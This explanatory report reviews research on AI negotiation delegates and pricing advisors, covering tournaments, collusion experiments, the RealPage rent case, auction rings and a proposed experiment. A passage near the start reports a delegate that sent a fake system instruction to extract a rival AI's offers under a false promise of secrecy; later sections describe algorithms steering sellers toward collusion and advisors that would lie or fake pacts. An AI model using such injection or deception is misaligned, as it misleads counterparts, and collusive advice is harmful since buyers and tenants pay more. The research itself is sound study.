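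Dominant delegates got better terms but reached fewer deals. One delegate, which was prompted to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness, ended up with little because other delegates often walked away from it. Warm delegates got somewhat worse terms but made enough extra deals to come out ahead. They also asked more questions and created more joint value.

The tournament doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. All the negotiations were between AI systems that met only once. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes him as saying that such a side may keep negotiating even when treated badly.

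Two of the most successful delegates affected their counterparts in opposite ways. One sent a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked the other AI to list its offers from opening bid to final one, promised that the answers would stay hidden, and then used them against that AI. This made it one of the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The second delegate worked through both sides' likely priorities and its own limits before making any offers. It earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues, was in about the top 1% for creating joint value, and ranked second for counterpart satisfaction.

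In Project Deal, by contrast, telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales once the researchers accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. The two results are compatible. A market of 69 people might be too small to reveal a modest effect. Anthropic's participants also gave their instructions in interviews of less than 10 minutes and traded with coworkers, while Vaccaro and colleagues' participants could test and revise their prompts and were competing for prizes.

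It is unclear how much of this applies to advisors. A user can soften an aggressive recommendation before acting on it, as some players did in the chip game, or ignore it, as most Diplomacy players did. The other bargainer may also be a person, who won't obey a hidden instruction to reveal his limit but may be more easily offended than an AI.

### When each outcome is likely

Advice to one bargainer mostly moves money between the two sides when price is the only issue and the other bargainer can't easily walk away. For example, if a tenant has to move in by Friday, the landlord can follow advice to charge more with little risk of losing the tenant. The danger to the tenant is greatest if only the landlord has good advice, because the tenant may never realise a better deal was possible.

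Advice is more likely to destroy value when both sides have alternatives, neither knows the other's limit, and both are told to hold firm. They can lose money even if they reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the delegates reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds instead of the 1.25 that would be best in theory, and the delay lost them 21–34% of the possible gains. Since a delegate's patience affects how much its side gets, each user may be tempted to make their own delegate more patient, even though waiting leaves less for both sides.

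Advice is most likely to benefit both sides when the deal has several parts that they value differently, as job offers, leases and supply contracts usually do. Even an advisor loyal only to its user has a reason to look for terms that benefit both sides, because the user can keep some of the added value.

But the counterpart can end up worse off even when the total is larger. Suppose the buyer's advisor finds the option of early delivery and also gets the total price down to $78. Their joint gains rise from $40 to $48, but the buyer gets $34 and the seller gets only $14, less than the $20 she would have had without any AI advice. Both do at least as well as before only if the price with early delivery is between $84 and $92. An advisor that serves only the buyer has no reason to let the price reach $84 unless the seller would refuse to sell for less.

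## When AI advice helps sellers or bidders cooperate at others' expense

When rival sellers keep their prices high together, like the two shops in the earlier example, their customers pay more. An AI that advises rival sellers could keep prices high without the sellers talking to each other. In experiments, such advice raised sellers' profits in one market game. It lowered prices in others, mostly because people undercut the prices an algorithm recommended. The US government has sued over software that recommended rents to competing landlords.

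### Why sellers face a social dilemma

*Cournot competition* is a standard model of a market with few sellers. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* uses a version in which three firms each choose an output from 0 to 100. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make.

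A firm's best response is half the difference between 99 and its rivals' total output. If the rivals produce 24.75 each, its best response is also 24.75, so the Nash equilibrium is for every firm to produce 24.75. The firms would earn more if they all produced less.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24.75 | 25.75 | 613 |
| Full collusion | 16.50 | 50.50 | 817 |

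Collusion is hard to sustain because each firm can gain by breaking it. If two firms each produce 16.50, the third earns the most by producing 33. Its profit is then 1,089, while the other two firms' profits fall to 545 each.

As with the two shops, solving the firms' social dilemma hurts the buyers. Economists measure buyers' gains as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. Moving from equilibrium to full collusion lowers those gains from 2,757 to 1,225. The buyers lose 2.5 points for every point the firms gain together.

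### Advice to produce less

In the experiment, 129 people in the UK played this game for 25 rounds in fixed groups of three. Some groups got no advice. In the others, an algorithm recommended an output to each player every round. From the second round on, its recommendation was the best response to what the player's rivals had produced in the previous round, plus a little random noise.

Some players each got their own best response as advice. Others got a shared recommendation, the average of the three best responses in their group. The rest got their own best response minus 8.25, the difference between the equilibrium and collusive outputs. The researchers didn't tell these players that their advice was biased.

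By the last round, players with the biased advice were producing less than everyone else.

| Biased advice compared with | Difference in output | Difference in profit |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | −6.13 | +265 |
| Shared unbiased advice | −5.93 | +252 |
| Individual unbiased advice | −3.40 | +109 |

The last row is the best measure of the bias, because both groups received individual advice and only one had the 8.25 subtracted. The groups' outputs differed by a statistically significant amount, but their profits did not (p = 0.086). The gap of 6.13 is larger partly because players without advice drifted above the equilibrium output, which the researchers had not expected.

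Players with the biased advice did not reach full collusion. The fitted trend puts their final output at about 21.5 each, which would make the price about 35, compared with 50.50 under full collusion. Even if everyone had followed the advice exactly, it would not have led to full collusion. When a firm's rivals cut their output, its best response rises, and so does a recommendation based on it. If all three firms follow the biased advice, the recommendation stays constant only when each produces about 20.6. The players' average output came close to that, although their individual choices often differed from the recommendations.

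The experiment was small, with about 11 groups in each condition, and its players competed only for tickets in a raffle with four £15 prizes. They also knew when the game would end, whereas real firms usually expect to keep competing. No condition combined biased advice with shared advice, which would have been closest to a single pricing service for a whole market.

### Two rules for recommending a high price

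Hunold and Werner (2025) tested shared advice in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*. They had 162 people play a game in which three sellers each choose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. Thirty simulated customers all buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the customers. After each round, there is a 95% chance of another. If all three sellers charge 10, each earns 100. If one charges 9 while the others stay at 10, that seller earns 270 and the others earn nothing.

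A third of the players got no recommendations. In the other groups, all three sellers saw the same recommended price each round and could ignore it. They knew that the algorithm was meant to raise their joint profits in the long run, but not how it worked. It followed one of two rules.

The first, which can be called the equilibrium rule, has four steps:

1. Recommend 10 in the first round.
2. Keep recommending 10 as long as all three sellers charge it.
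3. If any seller charges something else, recommend 1 for the next three rounds.
4. Then recommend 10 again.

The soft rule punishes less harshly:

1. Recommend 10 in the first round.
2. If all three sellers charged the same price in the last round, whatever it was, recommend 10.
3. If their prices differed, recommend the lowest of them.

Under the equilibrium rule, a seller who charges 9 gains 170 at once. If everyone then follows the advice, she loses 90 in each of the next three rounds. Her average loss is 244 after allowing for the chance that the game ends first, so she does better to charge 10. Two rounds of punishment would not quite deter her, because they would cost her only 167 on average.

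Under the soft rule, she also gains 170 by undercutting, but the algorithm then recommends 9 to everyone for one round before going back to 10. If the others follow this recommendation, she loses only about 10 for having undercut. So the soft rule recommends high prices that a loyal advisor would tell her to undercut.

Hunold and Werner expected both rules to raise prices, but neither did on average. The table shows the average market price in six sets of players for each condition.

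| | Lowest set | Median | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Equilibrium rule | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| Soft rule | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

The sellers did pay attention to the recommendations. When the recommended price rose by 1, their prices rose by an estimated 0.22 under the soft rule and 0.57 under the equilibrium rule. But in 86% of the markets with recommendations, at least one seller departed from the advice in the first round.

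Under the soft rule, this drove prices down. The algorithm recommended the lowest price from the round before, someone undercut that too, and the next recommendation was lower still. In many markets, every seller ended up charging 1. Since the prices then matched, the algorithm recommended 10 again, and the sellers ignored it.

The equilibrium rule left the average price about the same but made the results more varied. In some markets, prices settled at a high level after the first punishment, while in others sellers kept undercutting and setting off new punishments. The recommendations lowered prices most clearly in markets where sellers said they were less willing to punish unfair treatment. Hunold and Werner warn that a provider that knows its clients well could target its advice at the sellers most likely to sustain high prices.

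### Why the results differ

Biased advice helped sellers in the first experiment but not, on average, in the second. One likely reason is that sellers were much less tempted to cheat in the first. If all three Cournot firms follow the biased advice and produce about 20.6 each, a firm that switches to its best response raises its profit by only 9%, and its rivals still earn most of what they did before. In the pricing game, a seller who undercuts the others by 1 nearly triples her profit and leaves them with nothing.

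The two kinds of advice also changed differently after cheating. In the Cournot game, one firm's extra output changed its rivals' next recommendations only gradually. In the pricing game, a single low price could make the algorithm recommend a price of 1 to everyone for three rounds, and some groups never recovered.

These explanations are tentative because the experiments also differed in their players, their stakes and what the players knew about the algorithm. Earlier research generally found *more* collusion when firms set prices than when they set quantities, so the type of market alone can't explain the difference.

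### Whether sellers adopt a colluding algorithm

In both experiments, the researchers decided who got advice, but Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let sellers choose in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. Their 300 participants played five pricing games, each with two sellers and many rounds. Customers would pay at most 4.

A third of the players had no algorithm. Another third could use one as an advisor, which recommended a price each round but let them choose a different one. The rest could use it as a delegate, which set all their prices until the game ended. The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did, switched to 1 if either charged a different price, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1.

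On average, 82% of players adopted the advisor and 53% adopted the delegate, though both figures fell as players gained experience. By the fifth game, access to the algorithm had lowered prices, although the researchers had expected it to raise them.

| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Advisor available | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Delegate available | 3.16 | 2.72 |

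When both sellers used the delegate, the price was always 4. When both used the advisor, the price averaged about 2.5 because sellers kept overriding the advice. They often undercut a recommended price of 4, and they often charged more than 1 when the algorithm recommended punishment, which delayed the return to high prices.

Often only one of the two sellers used the delegate, and some of the other sellers took advantage of it. They charged 3 to take all the customers, charged 1 in the next round so that the algorithm would go back to charging 4, and then charged 3 again. This earned them an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, but it left the seller who delegated with only 15. The researchers think these players cared more about beating their rival than about their own earnings.

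So customers benefited when sellers kept the final say. This is somewhat reassuring about advisors, but less so about delegates, which colluded perfectly whenever both sellers used them. Normann and colleagues also cite a study of real petrol stations in Germany, by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, which suggests that it matters whether all the competitors use an algorithm. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins were higher if both used pricing algorithms, but about the same as under human pricing if only one did.

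### The RealPage rent case

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's software worked. It collected data from landlords on rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy, much of it confidential. RealPage used such data to train models that predicted how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease. For each building, the software combined these predictions with other information, including confidential data from competing buildings, and recommended a rent for each type of apartment.

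Other features pushed rents up. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. When a type of apartment reached its target occupancy, the software raised the recommended rent. Landlords could also set it to accept recommendations automatically.

The government alleged that the landlords had illegally agreed to share sensitive information and use software they knew would align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, because rival products couldn't match its store of confidential data.

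RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its current models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state.

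The settlement also protects the landlord's final say. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it hard to reject one. Each landlord must choose their own settings for automatic acceptance, and the software must let rents fall below the floor by as large a percentage as they can rise above the ceiling.

Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money is for people who rented in buildings that used the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. The court hasn't decided who was right, according to the settlement's official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental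 Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

Some states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. A judge ruled in July 2026 that four states and Washington, D.C., could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In September, a group of states argued in a separate court that the federal settlement doesn't end their claims.

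The experiments may understate the effect that software like this can have on prices. Hunold and Werner's algorithm gave sellers no new information about the market, so they had little reason to follow it except to collude. A landlord might follow RealPage's recommendations because they contain useful information about demand, and rents could move together even if nobody set out to collude.

### Laws on shared pricing algorithms

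The federal settlement binds only RealPage, but New York and California passed broader laws in 2025. New York's law forbids residential landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several landlords, whether or not the data is confidential.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits pressuring others to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

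These rules don't fit general-purpose AI systems well. Suppose two nearby landlords separately ask the same system what rent to charge, and it tells both that the local market can bear a 10% increase. If it used only public listings, it shared no confidential information. The landlords may not even know that they had the same advisor. Without an agreement or any pressure, California's law probably wouldn't apply. But the tenants would pay the same higher rent as if the landlords had agreed on it.

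### Shared advice in auctions

Bidders can cooperate at a seller's expense in much the same way. Suppose an item is worth $100 to one bidder and $80 to another, and the seller won't accept less than $30. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the two compete, the second drops out at $80, and the first wins and gains $20.

Now suppose both bidders ask the same advisor, and it tells the second to stay out. The first pays $30 and gains $70, and the seller loses $50. Economists call bidders who cooperate like this a ring.

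The ring is stable because the second bidder gains nothing by leaving it. If she bids, the first bidder will still outbid her. The advisor could also give her a reason to cooperate by having the two take turns over many auctions. The ring is more fragile in a first-price sealed-bid auction, because if the first bidder bids $30, the second can bid $31 and gain $49.

The damage also depends on how many bidders share the advisor. If a third bidder has a different advisor and values the item at $60, the ring only lowers the price in the ascending auction to $60.

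In the US, it is a crime for bidders to agree on such a scheme. An advisor to both bidders could use what each had told it to produce the same result without any agreement between them. To avoid this, it could advise each bidder without using what the other had said in confidence.

Online advertising already has intermediaries in this position. Search engines auction the ad space next to their results, and many advertisers leave their bidding to a few specialised agencies. An agency whose clients compete for the same keyword can save them money by lowering their bids.

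Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti examined nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions in *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021). When the agencies that bid for advertisers merged or bought each other, fewer agencies controlled more of the bidding. They estimated that the average increase in concentration from these deals reduced the search engine's revenue by about 11%. It is less clear that this was bad for society, because Google has a lot of market power too and advertisers may pass some of their savings on to customers.

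### What each view recommends to sellers

If one AI system advises all three firms in the Cournot game, its advice will be quite different under the four views, depending on whose interests it counts.

| Whose interests count | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's | 24.75 | 25.75 |
| All three firms' equally | 16.50 | 50.50 |
| The firms' and the buyers' equally | 33.00 | 1.00 |

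On the first view, the advisor recommends 24.75 if the firms meet once, which is better for buyers than collusion. If they keep meeting, it may recommend colluding, as it did for the two shops. If the firms make the same threat to stop cooperating for good, colluding pays when the chance of another round is at least 57%, unless the risk of fines and lawsuits outweighs the extra profit.

On the second view, the advisor would refuse to propose a price-fixing agreement or to pass on a rival's confidential data. The harder case is a seller who keeps her price high, hoping her rivals will do the same. Without an agreement, this is generally legal in the US. An advisor that follows only the law could recommend this tactic, but it would fail Heath's test, which permits only tactics that help make markets efficient.

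On the third view, the advice again depends on whether the advisor counts the buyers. With a welfare weight of 0.5 on everyone else, it recommends an output of about 28.3, which is more competitive than the equilibrium. With the same weight on rival firms and none on buyers, it recommends 19.8, which is partly collusive. If the advisor gave everyone equal weight, the price would only cover the cost of each unit, so the firms would earn nothing and have little reason to use the advisor.

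The fourth view is the most dangerous in this game if all the advisor's users are sellers, because the policy that maximises their total profit is the one a cartel would choose. The result improves if buyers use the same advisor and it counts their losses too. But if it advises all three firms, and the buyers who use it are representative of all buyers, more than two thirds of buyers would have to use it before its best policy led to lower prices than three separate loyal advisors would. A pricing service for landlords has no tenants among its clients, but a general-purpose assistant may have many. An advisor's developer could also decide to count everyone its advice affects, whether or not they use it, but that would be applying the third view to a policy.

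## Which advisor people would choose for themselves and for others

People choose which AI system to ask, so an advisor that protects others does little good if nobody uses it. If each partner in the running dilemma picks an advisor and follows its advice, picking an advisor has the same payoffs as picking an action, because a loyal advisor recommends defecting and a cooperative one recommends cooperating. The user does better with a loyal advisor whichever one her partner has, but she gains 4 or 5 if he uses the cooperative one. Two selfish users will therefore both pick loyal advisors and get 2 each, and each will wish the other had picked differently.

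The argument assumes that the partners meet once, care only about their own payoffs and can't see each other's advisors. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

The choice of advisor seems to matter most when people choose a selfish one. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played a repeated group game with AI assistants. Assistants that promoted cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that promoted selfishness had larger and more lasting effects.

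### The split over self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting several pedestrians and sacrificing its passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked US residents about such cases in six online surveys. In one, 76% said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy each type of car. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

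A further survey asked people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 for how comfortable they were with other people having it, but 33 for how likely they were to buy it themselves.

The split may depend on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths. Some people may be more willing to sacrifice their own interests than their family's, and a job candidate negotiating her salary may feel she is doing it for her family.

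Advisors create a similar temptation, but they differ from cars in several ways. Most negotiations are about money, which people may give up more readily than their lives. A user can also overrule an advisor, so she risks less by choosing a cooperative one. A business partner who learns that the user has a cooperative advisor may cooperate in return or take advantage of her, whereas pedestrians can't respond to how a car is programmed. There seems to be no published study of which advisor people say they would want for themselves and which for others.

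### What people consider appropriate

The closest evidence about language models concerns their use as delegates rather than advisors. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people how socially appropriate various choices were in the dictator and ultimatum games. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected choice matched the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought most people believed rather than their own opinion.

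In a representative UK sample, 1,153 people rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, but the second group gave lower ratings to every split that left the recipient with £7 or less. The largest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between adjacent answers.

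The gap for an equal split was almost as large, at 0.20, so participants seem to have objected partly to a model making the decision, not only to stinginess.

The ultimatum part used a representative US sample, with about 516 people in each of three conditions and 1,505 in total after exclusions. Both players were human in one condition. In the other two, a language model either made the offer or decided whether to accept it. Participants rated how appropriate it was to refuse each offer.

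Participants judged a model's refusals much as they judged a person's. They considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more appropriate to refuse a model's offer if it gave away over half of the money. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous at its user's expense.

This is only weak evidence against the third view, on which the advisor weighs everyone's interests. If λ, the weight on other people's payoffs, is below 1, the advisor has no reason to recommend offering more than it takes to get an offer accepted. In the dictator game, it would tell the user to keep everything, because each pound she gives costs her as much as the recipient gains. The participants' preference for equal splits reflects a concern for fairness that λ doesn't capture.

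The study also didn't ask which model people would use. Niszczota and Antoniou guess that attitudes to language models may be the opposite of those to cars, with people relying on models too much despite knowing that this harms society. In both cases, though, people would be choosing for themselves something they think is worse for society.

### Which delegates people pick

A few experiments have let people choose how a delegate behaves. In Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues' *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), groups of six played a game in which each player had 40 units of money and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it.

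When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they picked one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 did, and when they set the program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. Only 4 of the 48 people who set the rules chose never to contribute. With so few groups, the higher success rates could be due to chance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most participants said they would rather play for themselves. This fits with the preferences of the chip-trading players, 44% of whom preferred an advisor and 19% a delegate.

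Contributing in this game can be in a player's own interest. If the other five contribute 100 in total, a player who adds 20 keeps 20, while one who adds nothing keeps 4 on average. People seem to choose less cooperative delegates when generosity only costs them money. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a dictator-game experiment by John Hamman and co-authors in which people tended to pick the human agents who would give away the least. In some negotiation experiments, people also designed programs that bargained more selfishly than people usually do in person.

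### When competition makes providers serve their users

Providers may have their own aims. A drug company's AI, for example, may steer doctors towards its products. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when competition makes such providers serve their users well anyway. In its model, each provider commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that is best for her, talks to its AI and acts.

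The main result assumes that two conditions hold, at least approximately, for some group of providers. First, each provider's aims divide into separate parts, one for each user's action. Second, each user's interests are a weighted sum of the parts that concern her, with no negative weights. If providers can also tailor their AI to each user, every user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all these providers know. If she were doing worse, at least one provider would gain by offering her that AI, and she would switch to it.

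This can fail if each provider has to offer everyone the same AI. Suppose one provider gains 1 if Ann learns the truth and acts on it, and 2 if Bob stays uninformed and does nothing. A second provider has the same preferences with Ann and Bob reversed. If neither AI reveals anything, each provider gets 2. A provider that revealed the truth would inform both users and get only 1, so neither does. Collina and colleagues show that this doesn't happen under a stricter condition, where each provider's aims are a weighted sum of the users' own interests and its AI can reveal everything it knows.

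The model leaves out harm to third parties, because a user's payoff depends only on her own action and the state of the world. So the result doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where perfectly loyal advisors lead both users to defect. The first condition also excludes a provider that cares how its users' actions combine, as a common advisor would on the fourth view.

### When the user asks a second AI

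Users can consult more than one advisor. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an expert who wants a client's decision to be close to a target, but knows that the client may also ask a personal AI. Suppose an expert who gives some weight to the buyer's interests wants a seller to ask for $80, while the seller's personal AI recommends $90. The seller has no opinion of her own and averages the two recommendations if she consults both.

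If the expert simply recommends $80, a seller who also consults the AI asks for $85. If she is certain to consult it, the expert can recommend $70 and bring her back to $80. If the chance is 50%, the expert's best recommendation is $78, which leads her to ask for $78 without the AI and $84 with it. In general, the expert minimises the average squared distance from the target *r* by recommending

*r* + (*r* − *s*) × *pt* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*],

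where *s* is the AI's recommendation, *p* is the chance that the client consults it, and *t* is the weight she gives the AI divided by the weight she gives the expert. The full model adds a correction for the client's own prior opinion.

The expert must know or predict what the AI will say, how likely the client is to ask it and how much she trusts it. The client must also take the expert's recommendation at face value, although it is no longer what the expert wants her to do. An advisor that wanted to protect the buyer without misleading the seller couldn't use this tactic, so it would lose some influence to a loyal rival. The model counts only the distance from the expert's target, so harm to others matters only if the expert considered it when choosing that target.

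An experiment with 69 people tested a simple version of the tactic in forecasting tasks. The average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could be due to chance. In some rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They tried to in 54% of rounds when the code had four characters and 42% when it had ten. The tasks also changed between these rounds, so the longer code may not explain the drop. If it does, many people may use whichever advisor is easiest to reach.

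### Common rules for all providers

If every provider had to offer a cooperative advisor, and users followed its advice, both partners would get 5. A selfish user could support such a rule even though she wouldn't choose a cooperative advisor on her own.

The car surveys suggest that many people would oppose regulation. Average support for legally requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars, though they expect that opinions may change.

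Users who disliked a regulated advisor could run a model on their own computers, where rules for providers would have little effect. The rule would also have to distinguish partners who share work from sellers who collude to keep prices high. Narrower rules, such as a ban on helping with fraud, avoid that problem but don't solve the dilemma.

### Visible advisor types

A user might choose a cooperative AI if her partner could see it and would respond by cooperating. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this with AI delegates. Each player picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and sees which one the other player picked before acting. Some players are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction when both players cooperate.

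Suppose this satisfaction is worth 3 in the running dilemma. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. A conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI gains 6 when the AI persuades another conditional cooperator to cooperate instead of defecting (8 instead of 2), and loses 1 when matched with a selfish player. Some will therefore adopt it if more than one player in seven is a conditional cooperator.

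Suppose 40% of players are conditional cooperators, who defect on each other when neither has the moral AI. Three quarters of the conditional cooperators then adopt it. Conditional cooperators earn about 2.7 on average and selfish players 3.5, not counting the extra satisfaction. Both groups earn more than the 2 they would get if everyone defected, but selfish players gain more.

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in seven, and use of the moral AI falls to zero. This conclusion depends on people adopting whichever values earn more, which may happen slowly or not at all.

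Letting players refuse to deal with each other can prevent the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't, so even selfish players adopt it and everyone earns 5. But in other equilibria, selfish players still earn more. Refusing is also easier for someone choosing a business partner than for a tenant with few homes to choose from.

Making an AI's type visible works less well when the AI is only an advisor, because a selfish user could display a cooperative advisor and then ignore its advice and defect. Ao and Wu allow the moral AI to fail occasionally and leave its user free to defect, but with the payoffs above, their result requires this to happen less than about 29% of the time. An advisor exceeds that limit because it always leaves its user free to defect.

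People may also not reward the most cooperative type. In the experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 participants cooperated with fair AI agents about as often as people did with each other, but less often with selfish or cooperative ones. A label would also have to overcome the general distrust Dvorak and colleagues found when people knew an AI was deciding for their partner.

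### Weights that users set

Providers could instead let each user choose λ, but a selfish user will set it to zero, so the dilemma remains unless enough people want to be generous.

Some evidence suggests that people are more generous when they decide in advance. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they would when driving themselves, because programming made short-term selfish rewards less salient. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). But when Köbis and colleagues gave people a dial between accuracy and profit, most used it to cheat. A dial for λ might similarly let people choose selfishness without thinking about whom it hurts.

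A user could also choose a weight that applies only if her partner has chosen the same one. If delegates can check each other's settings, this works like the mediator described earlier, so even a selfish user has reason to choose it. Advisors could likewise recommend cooperating only if the settings match, but each user could still defect after seeing that they do.

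## How to test an advisor in an economic experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared advisors built on all four views. The following design is a proposal for one, and nobody has run it. Researchers would put people into groups of three and randomly assign each group to one of five conditions:

1. Nobody has an advisor.
2. The advisor recommends whatever earns its user the most.
3. The advisor does the same within limits. It never recommends a false statement, a broken promise or an agreement to keep bids low.
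4. The advisor gives everyone else's payoffs a welfare weight of 0.6.
5. The advisor picks the advice that gives all its users in the group the highest total payoff.

Each advisor would tell its users what it aims for, including the limits or the weight of 0.6. A program would work out the recommendations, and the same language model would explain all of them at about the same length. Otherwise, one advisor might do better just because it was friendlier or wrote more. Users could ask questions, but the model could not change the recommendation.

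Players could also send each other messages before they choose. Limits on lying make no difference in a game where nobody can say anything.

### Three games and what each advisor recommends

The first game is a public goods game with three players and ten rounds. In each round, each player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a pot, which the researchers double and divide equally among the players.

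The second game is a bargain that affects an outsider. A seller can make an item for 60 points, and a buyer values it at 100, but neither knows the other's figure. They can also agree on a production method that saves the seller 10 points but takes 20 points from the outsider, a third player who starts with 40.

The third game is a first-price sealed-bid auction with two bidders. The item's value to each bidder is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The third player is the seller, who receives the winning bid but makes no decisions.

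| Advisor | Public goods game | Bargain | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's payoff only | Keep everything in the last round | Use the cheap method, and lie if it pays | Bid half the item's value, or fake a pact |
| Same within limits | Keep everything in the last round, unless the user promised to give | Use the cheap method, but don't lie | Bid half the value |
| Weight of 0.6 | Give everything | Refuse the cheap method | Bid half the value |
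| One policy for all users | Give everything if at least two players are users | Use the cheap method, unless the outsider is a user | Bid a tenth of the value if both bidders are users and the seller isn't |

In the public goods game, a player who gives a point loses a third of a point and earns the other two players 4/3 between them. An advisor recommends giving if its welfare weight is above 1/4. The policy advisor tells two users to give, because together they get back 4/3 for each point that one of them gives, but it tells a lone user to keep her points, because she gets back only 2/3. A loyal advisor might recommend giving in the early rounds, but only if each point leads the other players to give more than half a point extra later.

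The bargain separates the third and fourth views. With a weight of 0.6, the outsider's loss counts for 12, more than the user could gain even by keeping the whole saving of 10. The policy advisor ignores that loss if the outsider isn't one of its users. The limits in the third condition allow the cheap method because it involves no lie, though limits based on Heath's test would forbid it.

In the auction, the loyal advisor and the one with a welfare weight recommend the same bid. The weight makes a higher bid more attractive because the seller receives more, but less attractive because the rival wins less often. If the rival bids half his value, these effects cancel out at any weight.

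The policy advisor's advice hurts the seller. When both bidders bid a tenth of their values, the average price falls from 33 to 7, and each bidder's average earnings rise from 17 to 30. But a bidder who persuades her rival to bid this way and then bids up to 10 herself earns about 41, so a loyal advisor would recommend the trick if it expected the rival to believe her.

### The order of events

A few days before the games, the researchers would measure how much each participant cares about other people's payoffs. They could ask her to make three choices, each between 5 points for both people and a split that gives the other person 1 point and her 6, 7 or 9. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, β is how much she dislikes being ahead. She turns down the 6 points if β is above 1/5, the 7 if it is above 1/3, and the 9 if it is above 1/2.

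The researchers need these answers before the advisor gives advice, because the advice might change them. The answers would also show which users want more than money. An advisor that maximises only their payoff would serve those users badly.

The groups would then play the three games in random order. Finally, each participant would play the running dilemma once, without an advisor, against a stranger from another group. This tests whether the advice has damaged cooperation, since a user who spent an hour hearing that giving doesn't pay might apply that lesson to someone new. The researchers would tell everyone that the strangers came from all five conditions, so that all participants had the same information about whom they might meet.

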